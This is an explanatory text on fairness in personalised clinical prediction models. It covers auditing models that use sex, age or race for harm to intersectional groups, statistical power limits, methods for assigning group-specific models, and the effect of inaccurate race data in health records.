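| Group | Ill | Healthy | Errors, pooled | Errors, with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Old women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Old men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 |

The pooled classifier predicts "healthy" for everyone, because 51 of the 101 people are healthy. The other model is linear, with a score of b for old men, b + f for old women, b + y for young men and b + f + y for young women. It predicts "ill" if the score is at least 0. To get old men right, b must be negative. To get old women and young men right, b + f and b + y must both be at least 0. But the young women's score equals

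(b + f) + (b + y) − b,

which is then always positive. The model therefore has to get at least one group wrong, and it makes the fewest errors by sacrificing the smallest group, the 24 young women. They would be better off leaving the form blank, and equally well off claiming to be old men. One extra term for being both young and female would remove every error.

Checking one attribute at a time would miss this harm. Errors fall from 25 to 24 among women and among young people, and from 25 to 0 among men and among old people. Every group defined by sex alone or age alone appears to benefit, so developers need to check intersectional groups, which combine several attributes.

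A model that uses group membership can also harm a group by chance, when the group's training data don't reflect its population. In another invented example from Suriyakumar and colleagues, 52% of a group's population is positive, but its training data contain 60 positive and 65 negative cases. A pooled classifier predicts "positive" for everyone in the group, while a model that uses group membership predicts "negative". Predicting "negative" lowers the group's error rate from 52% to 48% on the training data but raises it from 48% to 52% in the population.

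### The audit procedure

The audit requires only one extra model, the pooled classifier, if the developers have not already trained it.

1. Choose the groups, including intersectional ones, and the measure of error before looking at any results.
2. Train the pooled classifier on the same training data with the same algorithm, but without the sensitive attributes.
3. Apply both designs to patients whom the developers held back from training, and compare the errors in each group.
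4. Change the recorded group of each held-out patient to every other group in turn, and compare the errors again. With decoupled classifiers, this means running each group's patients through the other groups' models.
5. Test whether the differences are larger than chance would explain, allowing for the number of comparisons.

The choice of measure matters because two models with the same error rate can make different mistakes. For example, the hospital's strict and medium models for women had the same error rate, but the strict one missed almost twice as many sick women. An auditor who compared only error rates would rate the two models as equally good.

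Step 4 can't test how group membership affects ranking if the model uses it only to add a fixed amount to each group's scores. Changing a group's label then shifts all its members' scores by the same amount, so their order and the group's AUC stay the same.

Held-out data are essential for testing decoupled classifiers. Ustun and colleagues show that if each group's model makes the fewest possible errors on that group's training data, both conditions hold automatically on those data. The algorithm could have chosen the pooled classifier or another group's model, and would have done so if either had made fewer errors. A model that has merely memorised a small group's training data will therefore pass any check on those data.

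### Testing for harm and testing for benefit

To look for harm, the auditor assumes that there is none and asks whether the data contradict this:

H₀: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀), the group is no worse off;
H₁: R_g(h_g) > R_g(h₀), the group is worse off.

To show a benefit, the auditor has to start from the opposite assumption:

H₀: R_g(h_g) ≥ R_g(h₀), the group is no better off;
H₁: R_g(h_g) < R_g(h₀), the group is better off.

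Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the test for harm in words, but the inequalities they print are for the test for benefit, so anyone who copies their formulas should check the direction of the inequalities. The test for envy-freeness uses another group's model, h_k, in place of h₀.

Ustun and colleagues compare error rates with the McNemar test, which counts only the people whom exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. Suppose the hospital holds back data on 300 women for testing (the figure is invented).

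| | Women's model right | Women's model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled classifier right | 250 | 17 |
| Pooled classifier wrong | 7 | 26 |

The pooled classifier misclassifies 33 women (11%), and the women's model misclassifies 43 (14.3%). The whole difference comes from the 24 women whom only one model misclassifies, 17 of them by the women's model and 7 by the pooled classifier. If the models were equally accurate, each of these women would be equally likely to fall in either group. The probability of 17 or more falling in the first group would then be the same as that of 17 or more heads in 24 coin tosses, which is 3.2%. This is fairly strong evidence of harm.

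This is weaker evidence if the auditor has made many comparisons. With m groups, there are m comparisons with the pooled classifier and m(m − 1) with other groups' models, or m² in total. With six groups, that is 36 tests. At a significance level of 10%, these would produce three or four false alarms on average even if every model were equally accurate for every group.

The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With two sexes and four tests, a level of 10% becomes 2.5%, and the result of 3.2% is no longer significant. With 36 tests the level is 0.28%, and the 24 women would have to split at least 20 to 4 for the result to be significant.

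The correction reduces false alarms but makes real harm easier to miss. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that assuming no harm by default is optimistic. They justify the assumption by noting that their models meet both conditions on the training data, but an overfitted model would too. They also mention the reverse test, which accepts separate models only if there is enough evidence for them.

A hospital that has promised to do no harm has good reason to prefer the reverse test, or at least to report a range of plausible effects for each group, because a range is more informative than "no significant harm". For the 300 women, the 95% range runs from a 0.2-point to a 6.5-point increase in the error rate.

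For measures other than the error rate, Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend a bootstrap test. The auditor repeatedly resamples the held-out patients with replacement and observes how much the difference between the models varies.

### Six clinical data sets

Suriyakumar and colleagues used this kind of audit on six clinical data sets, training on 80% of the patients and testing on the rest. The attributes were age and sex in five data sets, and age and HIV status in the sixth, which comes from the study behind the SAPS II score for intensive care. They tried logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. For each, they compared three ways of using the attributes: entering them as separate inputs, entering one input for each intersectional group, and selecting a separate model for each such group.

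The table shows how many percentage points lower each logistic regression design's test error was than the pooled classifier's. A negative number means the error was higher.

| Prediction | Attributes as inputs, overall | Separate models, overall | Separate models, best group | Separate models, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | −1.0 | 7.0 | 21.7 | −7.8 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock (eICU) | −0.4 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
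| Death after cardiogenic shock (MIMIC) | 0.3 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Heart disease | −1.3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −8.4 |
| Death in intensive care (MIMIC) | −0.2 | 3.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 |
| Death in intensive care (SAPS) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −23.3 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe adding the attributes as inputs as the standard way to build a clinical model. It lowered overall error on only one of the six data sets, and on four it significantly violated one of the two conditions for at least one group. There were such violations on five data sets when performance was measured by AUC or by calibration error. These tests used a significance level of 10%.

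The researchers had also rebalanced the data to make the outcome similarly common in each group. That probably removed much of the difference that an extra input for each group could have corrected, so using the sensitive attributes might help more on the original data.

Separate models improved overall accuracy on five data sets, but their effects on individual groups varied widely. For cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood, separate models removed every violation in the MIMIC data but raised the worst-affected group's error rate by 8.6 percentage points in the eICU data. In the SAPS data, they increased the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10%.

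Some of these numbers are very uncertain. The heart disease data set has 181 patients, so the test set has about 36, or nine for each of the four groups. In a group of nine, one misclassified patient changes the error rate by 11 percentage points.

Changing a model to remove harm to one group sometimes harmed another. In the eICU data, the model with sex and age as separate inputs harmed older men. Using an input for each intersectional group removed that harm but harmed older women. The best design also depended on the type of model. With logistic regression, inputs for intersectional groups worked best on the eICU data and separate models worked best for predicting deaths in the MIMIC data. With neural networks, the reverse was true. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that checking for harm is the most reliable way to avoid it.

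Ustun and colleagues had found the same unpredictability on five data sets about income, reoffending, sleep apnoea and lung cancer. Training a separate logistic regression for every intersectional group produced significant violations on three of them. Splitting by only one attribute also produced violations on three, partly because a split that suits women as a whole can harm a smaller group of women. Their method, recursive decoupling, chooses which groups to split. It produced no violations when it trained each model to make as few errors as possible, but it produced violations on four of the five when it used logistic regression.

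### The kidney-injury audit

Suriyakumar and colleagues did a more detailed audit using data on patients with acute kidney injury who were receiving continuous dialysis in intensive care. The paper reports 2,066 patients in the main text but 1,722 in an appendix. The audited model, a logistic regression with sex and race as extra inputs, predicted which patients would die, and about half did. Gains in the table are percentage-point reductions in test error compared with the pooled classifier.

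| Group | Error with sex and race as inputs | Gain from these inputs | Gain from a separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.5% | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| White women | 21.9% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Other women | 20.4% | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Black men | 29.4% | −2.7 | 15.6 |
| White men | 21.9% | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Other men | 25.3% | −1.9 | 1.3 |
| Everyone | 27.1% | 1.4 | – |

Using sex and race improved average performance but significantly harmed Black men and men in the "other" race category. Men in the "other" category would have had an error rate 5.6 percentage points lower if they had reported a different race. In the wider dispute over using race in clinical formulas, this is evidence that including race can reduce accuracy for the patients it is supposed to help.

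The model misclassified 55.5% of Black women, which is worse than tossing a coin. It still satisfies rationality for this group because the pooled classifier's error rate was even higher, at 59%. Both conditions compare the available models with each other, so a group can pass when all of them are bad. An audit therefore also has to report each group's actual error rate.

The simplest remedy is to use the pooled classifier for any group that does worse without it. This restores rationality and requires no new model. The hospital could also use whichever of the three models works best for each group. Black women and Black men would then have separate models, but white men would not.

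The 33-point gain for Black women is probably overstated, however. The test set had about 413 patients, or about 69 per group if the groups were equal in size. If developers use the same patients to pick the best model and to measure its accuracy, the measured accuracy will be partly due to luck. They need another set of patients to confirm the gain.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also suggest that the hospital could stop asking men for their race, which they say would lower the overall error rate by 1%. But white men gained 8.1 points from the model that used sex and race, and they could lose much of that gain. A hospital that wants the best available model for every group would do better to switch only the two groups that were harmed.

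### How much harm an audit can detect

An audit that finds no significant harm may simply have tested too few people. For a McNemar test, the number needed depends on q, the share of the group for whom exactly one of the models is right, and on ε, the true increase in the error rate:

people needed ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × q / ε².

Here z₁ and z₂ depend on how often the auditor is willing to raise a false alarm and to miss real harm. The table assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm, a 20% chance of missing the harm, and q = 8%, as among the 300 women. The last column applies the Bonferroni correction for six groups.

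| True increase in the error rate | Held-out people needed in the group, one test | With 36 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 200 | 470 |
| 3 points | 550 | 1,300 |
| 1 point | 4,900 | 11,800 |

An auditor would need to hold back data on about 730 women over 60 to detect the 2.6-point increase in that group, even for a single test, but the apnoea data set contains only 123 such women.

More groups create another problem. The figure that matters most is the result for the worst-affected group, which Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, call the benefit of personalization:

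the smallest value of R_g(h₀) − R_g(h_g) over all groups g.

A negative value means that at least one group is worse off, but the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. Suppose an audit covers 32 groups of 100 people each, and the two models are equally accurate for every group. With q = 8%, the group with the lowest estimate will appear, on average, to lose about 6 percentage points of accuracy.

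Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that in the worst case, no statistical test can overcome this shortage of data. Suppose an auditor wants to distinguish a model that improves accuracy by at least one point in every group from a model that harms some group. With data on 50,000 people, if the model uses more than three yes-or-no attributes, every possible test is unreliable for some populations. With data on all 8 billion people, the limit is 18 attributes. As a rule of thumb, the number of people in each group should exceed the number of groups.

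Their definition of an unreliable test is confusing. They average the rates of false alarms and missed benefits, so pure guessing gives 50%, but their formula can produce values close to 100%. The formula most likely describes the sum of the two rates, in which case their limits mark where an average error of 25%, not 50%, becomes unavoidable.

*When Machine Learning Gets Personal* gives a tighter formula that avoids this problem. To keep open the possibility of an average error of at most v with k yes-or-no attributes, each group needs at least

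ln(1 + 4 × 2ᵏ × (1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

people. For a gain of one point and v = 25%, one attribute requires about 11,000 people in each of the two groups, and three attributes require about 22,000 in each of eight. By this formula, 50,000 people are enough for only one attribute.

These limits are much more pessimistic than most real audits require, because they allow for a population in which exactly one of the two models is right about each person. If the models usually agree, as they did for the 300 women, chance has less effect and smaller samples are enough. The limits are most useful as a warning against adding attributes without a plan for testing them.

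Whether a test can detect an effect also depends on the effect's size. In one example from *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, a model predicted which patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. On 13,337 test patients, adding age group and race lowered the error rate by 0.6 points for older White patients but raised it by 2.2 points for younger non-White patients. The developers wanted to know whether every group gained at least 0.2 points. For a gain that small, the formula implies that any test would have an average error above 40%, so they can't tell from this data. The minimum error would fall to about 15% for a gain of 2 points, so the same audit may still be able to detect serious harm.

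If there is too little data even for that, the hospital can test fewer groups, collect more data or keep the pooled classifier. Suriyakumar and colleagues favour not asking for sensitive information unless there is evidence that it helps.

### What the averages leave open

A model can meet both conditions and still harm individuals. Suppose the counts for the 300 women were reversed, so that the women's model was right about 17 women whom the pooled classifier got wrong, and wrong about 7 whom the pooled classifier got right. The error rate would fall from 14.3% to 11%, which satisfies rationality, but seven women would get a wrong diagnosis because the hospital used their sex. Ustun and colleagues write that a majority of each group would choose its assigned model, but rationality guarantees only that at least half of the people affected by the choice of model benefit from the assigned one.

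Those seven women might have something in common that the auditors didn't check, such as asthma. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) objects more generally that group criteria protect the average member but may allow blatant unfairness to one person or even to large subgroups. Auditors can split the groups by asthma too, but each further split leaves fewer people in each group.

The conditions also allow gaps between groups to grow. In the apnoea data that Ustun and colleagues used, separate logistic regressions for six groups caused no significant violations of the conditions, but the largest difference in accuracy between groups widened by 12.5 points. Someone who thinks a hospital should serve all groups equally well would object to the wider gap.

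Another approach applies the envy test to each person instead of each group. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) proposes envy-freeness to judge fairness without the measure of similarity between people that *Fairness Through Awareness* requires. The test works best when people know which outcome they want, as loan applicants do. A patient who wants an accurate diagnosis cannot tell in advance which model will be right, and the hospital can only estimate each model's accuracy from other patients.

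Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend that anyone who tells a patient about the average gain from using a sensitive attribute should also explain how much the attribute changed that patient's own prediction and how well the test data represented people like them.

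## Choosing which groups get their own model when data are scarce

An audit can show that a small group does worse with its own model, but developers still have to decide which groups should share a model. This becomes harder when they combine attributes. Two sexes, four age bands and five racial categories make 40 intersectional groups, and each additional attribute divides every group again.

Dividing the skin images in Ham10000 by sex and age leaves few malignant cases in each group. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, count 9,948 usable images, 1,438 of them malignant. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, divide the patients into eight groups by sex and four age bands, and keep 10% of the images for testing. Each group then has an average of 124 test images, about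 18 of them malignant. With so few, one missed cancer changes a group's miss rate by almost six percentage points, and groups such as women over 80 probably have far fewer cases than average.

A model for a small group can sometimes learn from data on similar groups, though it is hard to know which groups are similar enough. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) suggests that a model could learn about Black women partly from data on Black men, but only in very specific circumstances.

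### Growing a tree of models

Ustun and colleagues use the data to choose which groups get their own model. Their method, recursive decoupling, arranges the models in a tree. For example, a hospital might split its patients by sex and then split only the men by age. It would have one model for young men, one for old men and one for all women.

Two yes-or-no attributes allow nine such trees, three allow 244, and four allow more than 238,000, counting different orders of the same splits separately. Recursive decoupling therefore builds one tree step by step instead of trying them all.

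1. Start with the pooled classifier for everyone.
2. Take each group that currently has a model, try splitting it by each attribute not yet used there, and train a new model on each part. Skip any split that leaves a part with too few people, for instance fewer people than features.
3. Keep the split with the lowest risk of violating rationality or envy-freeness, save a copy of the tree, and repeat until no split is possible.

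The risk score in step 3 adds up one term for each comparison between a group's assigned model and an alternative:

4 × exp(−n × gap² / 2).

Here n is the number of training examples from the group, and the gap is how much lower the group's training error is with its assigned model. With 2,000 examples and a gap of 10 percentage points, the term is about 0.0002. Either reducing the gap to 5 points or reducing the group to 500 examples would alone raise it to 0.33. A group a quarter of the size needs twice the gap for the term to stay the same.

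Anyone implementing this formula should check the sign of the gap before squaring it, because squaring makes a group that does 10 points worse look as safe as one that does 10 points better. A group can do worse when several intersectional groups share a model that suits most of them but not all.

### Pruning on held-out data

The developers save one candidate tree at each step, producing a series from the pooled classifier to the most finely divided tree. They then test every candidate on held-out data, comparing each intersectional group's model with the pooled classifier and with every other model in the tree. They discard any tree that fails a test.

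The tests cover all intersectional groups, even those that share a model, but larger trees need more tests. Twelve groups and nine models require 108 tests, so for an overall significance level of 10%, the Bonferroni correction sets the level for each test at 0.09%. A test that strict could easily miss moderate harm to a small group.

The developers choose among the surviving trees by their error rates. Suppose a small group makes up 10% of patients.

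| | Small group's error | Everyone else's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 20% | 15% | 15.5% |
| Tree B | 25% | 10% | 11.5% |

A hospital would choose tree A to minimize the error for its worst-served group, or tree B to minimize the average error. If the hospital's records over-represent some groups, it can weight the average by each group's share of the real population.

### Why the method counts errors directly

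Most learning algorithms minimise something other than the number of errors. Logistic regression, for example, minimises a penalty that keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. If a laboratory mix-up gives one patient an extreme blood result, logistic regression may move its cutoff to reduce that patient's penalty, even if this misclassifies two ordinary patients. In a small group, this can make the group's own model less accurate than the pooled classifier, even on the group's training data.

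Ustun and colleagues instead look for the linear classifier with the fewest training errors, which ensures that a group's own model meets both conditions on the training data. The tree can also grow until every intersectional group has its own model, so the method always considers the finest division before choosing a coarser one.

They find this classifier with integer programming. A solver chooses the feature weights that minimize the number of people the classifier gets wrong, which it counts using a variable for each person that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. This can take impractically long in the worst case, but in their experiments the solver often finished in minutes.

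The error rate is a poor measure of a model when few people have the condition. The hospital's first model misclassified 11% of women, but a rule that never flagged a woman would misclassify only 10%, even though it would miss every case of pneumonia. Ustun and colleagues rebalanced the outcomes within each group before training. A hospital could also count each missed case as several errors.

### How much data a guarantee needs

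They also prove a condition under which separate models satisfy rationality and envy-freeness with probability at least 1 − δ. Each group needs at least

[64 ln|H| + 4 ln(2|Z|² / δ)] / ε²

training examples. |H| is the number of classifiers the learner can choose from, |Z| is the number of groups, and ε is the smallest gap in training error between the group's own model and any alternative.

For two groups, a million possible classifiers, a gap of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this gives (884 + 20) / 0.01, or about 90,000 people per group. A gap of 0.05 would require about 360,000. If two models do equally well for a group, the gap is zero and no amount of data is enough. Adding groups hardly changes the number of people needed in each, but it raises the total. With 32 groups, each needs about 93,000 people, or about three million in all.

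The largest data set in their experiments had 62,916 people in four groups, so none of the experiments met this condition. The models may still have worked, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Like the earlier bounds for limited data, it has to cover the worst case. The figure is a warning against trusting gaps in training error, but it is far too pessimistic for planning a study. A held-out test compares only the few models already trained, so it needs far fewer people.

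### Results on five data sets

Ustun and colleagues used half of each data set for training, a quarter for pruning and a quarter for testing. The table compares recursive decoupling, trained to make the fewest errors, with a separate logistic regression for every intersectional group. Each gain is the increase in accuracy over the pooled classifier, in percentage points, for the group that improved most.

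| Prediction | People | Groups | Models in the tree | Largest gain, tree | Largest gain, separate regressions | Violations, separate regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 49,440 | 12 | 9 | 10.0 | 17.6 | 1 |
| Sleep apnoea | 3,016 | 6 | 2 | 30.8 | 13.7 | 0 |
| Rearrest | 7,168 | 6 | 2 | 2.2 | 11.5 | 3 |
| Lung cancer | 62,916 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Violent reoffending | 10,960 | 6 | 6 | 14.4 | 13.6 | 0 |

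The trees narrowed the accuracy gap between groups on three data sets and widened it by less than two points on the other two. They caused no detected violations, but the apnoea test set had only about 125 people per group, so harm of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

Avoiding violations sometimes came with smaller gains. On the rearrest data, the tree's largest gain was 2.2 points, compared with 11.5 for separate regressions, which caused three violations. A simpler design, two logistic regressions split by a single attribute, gained more than the tree (up to 7.7 points) without any detected violation.

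The 30.8-point gain for apnoea is hard to attribute to a good choice of groups, because the tree had only two models and splitting the same data into two logistic regressions gained at most 1.2 points. The difference probably comes from the training method, or from a pooled classifier that performed unusually badly on one group.

### Letting a group keep the broader model

Another limitation of recursive decoupling is that when it splits a group, every part gets a new model. If men need their own model, women get one trained only on women, even if the pooled classifier worked better for them.

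Deng and Hsu (2024), in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, use MGL-Tree to decide which groups get their own model. It starts with everyone and moves down to smaller groups, such as women and then older women. Each group inherits the model of the broader group above it and switches to its own only if that lowers its training error by a set margin. So women can keep the pooled classifier while men get a new model, and older women can still get their own later.

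The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a group a quarter the size of another has to show twice the improvement. With this margin, the theory guarantees that no other model in the same family beats a group's assigned model by more than twice the margin, which approximately satisfies both rationality and envy-freeness.

However, the theoretical margin is too large to use. With a million possible classifiers, seven groups and 95% confidence, it exceeds 1 for any group with fewer than about 11,900 people, so no such group could get its own model. Developers have to pick a smaller margin and check the result on held-out data.

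The same analysis shows why training a separate model for every small group can also hurt the larger groups that contain them. If women are split into 16 equal-sized groups, each with its own model, the bound on the error from limited data for women as a whole is about four times what it would be with one model for all women.

Deng and Hsu tested MGL-Tree on 12 US census data sets, with groups defined by attributes such as race, sex and age. It consistently matched or beat both the pooled classifier and the groups' own models. When predicting employment in California, it mostly chose models for the smallest groups. When predicting income there, it often kept a broader model, such as the one for everyone. As with other ways of splitting, simple models gained the most. The improvements were largest for very simple decision trees and smallest for random forests and gradient boosting.

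### Separate representations for images

Small groups rarely have enough images to train a whole network. In FairSDE, the selection method of Tan and colleagues, all groups share one network, so a small group needs only its own output layer. For two groups and two diagnoses, the output layers add only 2,052 parameters.

Separate output layers help little if the features they receive blur the differences between groups. FairSDE therefore trains the network to make each patient's group easy to recognise from the features, which is the opposite of adversarial training. It also learns a central point for every combination of group and diagnosis, pulls the matching images towards that point, and pushes the points apart. For each group, developers then use validation images to choose between its expert model and the pooled classifier.

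The table shows the AUC for the worst-served group, averaged over three runs. "Plain output layers" are separate layers on top of an ordinary network's features.

| Images | Groups | Pooled | Plain output layers | FairSDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Sex | 0.828 | 0.822 | 0.835 |
| Skin | Age | 0.751 | 0.737 | 0.760 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.815 | 0.816 | 0.819 |
| Chest X-rays | Race | 0.817 | 0.819 | 0.822 |
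| Eye scans | Sex | 0.805 | 0.842 | 0.812 |
| Eye scans | Race | 0.781 | 0.804 | 0.786 |

FairSDE improved on the pooled classifier every time, but always by less than 0.01. On the eye scans, its gains were smaller than the variation between runs, and plain output layers did much better. Developers could include plain layers as a third option for each group, since training them takes very little extra work.

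The promise of no harm also depends on the validation images being representative. In one run on the eye scans, the selection kept the pooled classifier for a group whose expert model was slightly better on the test images. With only 300 validation scans, the selection could also harm a group by choosing an expert model that is worse than the pooled classifier.

### Group-specific layers without a group label

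PecMan, the method of Zhang and colleagues, requires each patient's group only in training, whereas FairSDE also requires it at prediction time. The developers first train shared feature layers on all patients' images, then freeze them and train one output layer per group on that group's images. For each new image, a second network, called the gate, determines which output layers to use and whether to consult a clinician. A final model combines their predictions.

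The gate can use several output layers for the same image, and combining layers also worked well on CIFAR-10S.

Zhang and colleagues varied clinicians' share of the cases from none to all and measured the average AUC. PecMan reached 97.6% on skin images, 92.9% on mammograms and 93.0% on MIMIC chest X-rays, compared with 95.9%, 92.1% and 91.4% for the best competing methods.

These figures depend partly on how the clinicians were simulated. On skin images, the simulated clinicians were right 98% of the time, and their mistakes were random rather than concentrated on difficult cases. Real doctors often struggle with the same images that models do, so combining their answers would probably help less than it did in the simulation.

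It is also unclear how much the group-specific layers contribute. When the system left half of the skin images to the AI, about 30% of the images that the gate sent to a group-specific layer went to the layer for the other sex. This did little damage because each layer also worked adequately for the other sex, which suggests the two layers had not specialised much. PecMan beat a version with one shared model, but that version could not combine the model with the clinician as PecMan could and had to choose between them. The tests used only two groups at a time, so they did not cover intersectional groups.

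### Learning the groups from the data

The groups that matter most for prediction may not be demographic. In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) train a small neural network to divide people into groups by their features, and at the same time train a logistic regression for each group. The method needs no demographic data in training or at prediction.

On credit data from 1,000 people, the pooled classifier was 70.7% accurate. Training a separate classifier for each sex lowered accuracy to 65.9%, while using the learned groups raised it to 74.2%. On income data, accuracy was 81.3% for the pooled classifier, 80.7% with a split by race and 83.4% with the learned groups.

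Part of this improvement probably comes from extra flexibility, since several regressions selected by a neural network can fit patterns that one regression cannot. A single neural network would have been a fairer comparison. A standard clustering algorithm also achieved much of the gain, reaching 73.2% on the credit data and 82.9% on the income data. Cai and colleagues also report results from the training settings that scored best on each data set, so their method might perform less well in practice.

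A more basic problem with their objective is that training can reduce envy by making the other model worse for a person, which helps nobody. This can happen because, with two groups, the objective rewards errors by the other model, though only a third as heavily as it penalises errors by the person's own model.

The two fairness conditions apply only to the learned groups. Even if each of those groups prefers its own model, Black women, who may be spread across several of them, could still do worse than with the pooled classifier. Cai and colleagues found no violations for their learned groups on three data sets and compared this with Ustun and colleagues' results for demographic groups, but the comparison left out the version of recursive decoupling that had also caused no violations.

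*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also trains a separate output layer for each discovered group. It notes that the benefit depends on sending each case to the right layer and on how well each layer learns, so small samples can still be a problem when groups are discovered.

Masroor and colleagues use discovered groups only in training. They cluster medical images by appearance, then train one model to do well on every cluster. With the best training method they tried, the average AUC of the worst-served demographic group was 0.869, compared with 0.851 when the same method used demographic groups. The average gap between groups fell from 0.082 to 0.067, but with another method it grew from 0.095 to 0.106.

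The method comes with a proof that protecting every cluster also protects every demographic group, but the proof applies only when each demographic group is made up of whole clusters. On the skin images, all seven clusters contained both men and women, so the proof does not cover those two groups, and the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

### What to try first

The methods differ most in what they need once the system is in use.

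| Method | Group labels in training | Needed at prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive decoupling | Yes | Features and the attributes that select the person's model |
| MGL-Tree | Yes | Features and the attributes that select the person's model |
| FairSDE | Yes | Image and group |
| PecMan | Yes | Image, and a clinician for some cases |
| Learned groups with separate models | No | Features |
| Appearance clusters with one model | No | Image |

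A tree can reduce the number of questions a hospital has to ask. If all women share one model, for example, the hospital can select it without asking a woman her age. But the hospital still needs demographic labels for the audit, whichever method it uses.

A sensible order is to begin with the designs that need the least data from each group.

1. Set aside data for choosing models and for a final test, then count the people with and without the condition in every intersectional group. If a group is too small to test a separate model, do not give it one.
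2. Train a strong pooled classifier and a version with the attributes as inputs. Keep both as options for every group.
3. Try separate models that still share data. For images, this means separate output layers on shared features. For tabular data, it means training each group's model on everyone, with less weight on other groups.
4. Split large groups before small ones, and let each group keep the broader model unless its own does better on held-out data.
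5. Audit the chosen combination on the final test data, including intersectional groups that share a model. If a group does worse than with the pooled classifier, switch it back and confirm the change on new data.
6. If the attribute will not be available at prediction, consider a gate or learned groups, but first compare them with a single model that is equally flexible.

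## When the attribute is missing, wrong or withheld

Even if a hospital chooses its groups well and trains a good model for each, it can still use the wrong model for a patient because the entry that selects the model is blank or mistaken. The hospital then has to decide whether to ask the patient, guess, or use a model that does not need to know the patient's group.

### How often the record is wrong

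Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked the parents of 4,333 children in Michigan for their child's race and compared the answers with the medical records. Even after merging detailed categories into five or six broad ones, they found that the records matched for only 79% to 88% of children, depending on the health system. The records missed Black children more often than they mislabeled other children as Black. At least 97% of the children recorded as Black were Black according to their parents, but the records listed only 71% to 91% of Black children as Black. The researchers suggest that staff who feel uncomfortable asking may enter their best guess.

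Adult records have similar problems. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* found that recorded race differed from patients' own answers for 13% of the 117 people surveyed at an academic medical centre. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison in which records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients.

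### Sending patients to the wrong model

Suppose a share m of group g gets the model of group k. If the mistakes in the records are unrelated to which patients the models get wrong, the group's error rate becomes

(1 − m) × R_g(h_g) + m × R_g(h_k).

Separate models still beat the pooled classifier for that group as long as m is below

[R_g(h₀) − R_g(h_g)] / [R_g(h_k) − R_g(h_g)].

Suppose a diagnostic system has one model for Black children and another for White children. In this hypothetical example, the error rate for Black children is 10% with their own model, 12% with a pooled classifier and 20% with the White children's model. The system can then send up to 20% of Black children to the wrong model before the pooled classifier would make fewer errors for Black children overall.

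One of the Michigan health systems had 265 Black children in the study. The table applies the invented error rates to that system's actual records and compares two ways of handling children whose record does not determine which model to use.

| Entry in the record | Black children | Error if the default is the White children's model | Error if the default is the pooled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
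| Black | 188 | 10% | 10% |
| White | 16 | 20% | 20% |
| Another category | 39 | 20% | 12% |
| Blank | 22 | 20% | 12% |
| All | 265 | 12.9% | 11.1% |

Software that treats every unclear case as a member of the largest group would send 29% of Black children to the wrong classifier, and they would do worse than with no separate classifiers. Using the pooled classifier for unclear cases instead keeps almost half of the two-point gain. This requires no additional model, since the developers already need a pooled classifier for the audit.

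An audit that sorts children by recorded race would miss the problem. The error rate for Black children would look close to 10%, because nearly everyone recorded as Black is Black and got the right model. The 16 Black children recorded as White make up only 1.7% of the children recorded as White, too few to change that group's error rate noticeably. To find the misdirected children, the hospital has to ask a sample of families for their child's race and repeat the audit using their answers.

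### Categories that do not fit

For some patients, no single entry would be right. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, surveyed the families of 561 patients at a children's hospital in Kansas City. Families reported more than one racial or ethnic identity for 27% of patients, but the records showed more than one for only 12%. *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* reports that records from another hospital's emergency department misidentified all 15 non-Hispanic multiracial children in the study's sample.

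The form can cause errors. At the Kansas City hospital, a field named "Nationality" was meant to record ethnic background, which confused staff and families. Answers also depend on who gives them. For 18 of the 96 teenagers who reported an identity, a caregiver reported something different, though often the two answers differed only in how specific they were.

Freed and colleagues found that longer lists of categories create more opportunities for error, so adding categories does not easily solve the problem of choosing a classifier for patients with more than one racial identity. A rule that assigns each patient to one group does not solve it either. For their comparison, Freed and colleagues counted a child with Black and White parentage as Black. This is a reasonable way to match records, but it does not show that a model for Black children would predict best for that child. A hospital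 can record every identity a family gives, use the pooled classifier for these patients by default, and switch only if tests on enough of them favour another model.

An overused "other" category is a warning sign. In the health system from the worked example, 201 of the 1,537 records were marked "other", although only 100 parents had chosen it.

### Letting people decline

Patients may also know an attribute but prefer not to report it. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal et al., 2023) proposes *participatory systems*, which let each person choose whether to report an attribute and show them beforehand how much reporting it should improve their prediction. In these systems, reporting an attribute must lower the expected error for the people who report it, and each group must do at least as well by reporting nothing as it would with the pooled classifier.

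In the earlier invented example, where the model misclassified all 24 young women, letting them withhold the attribute would reduce the total number of errors from 24 to zero.

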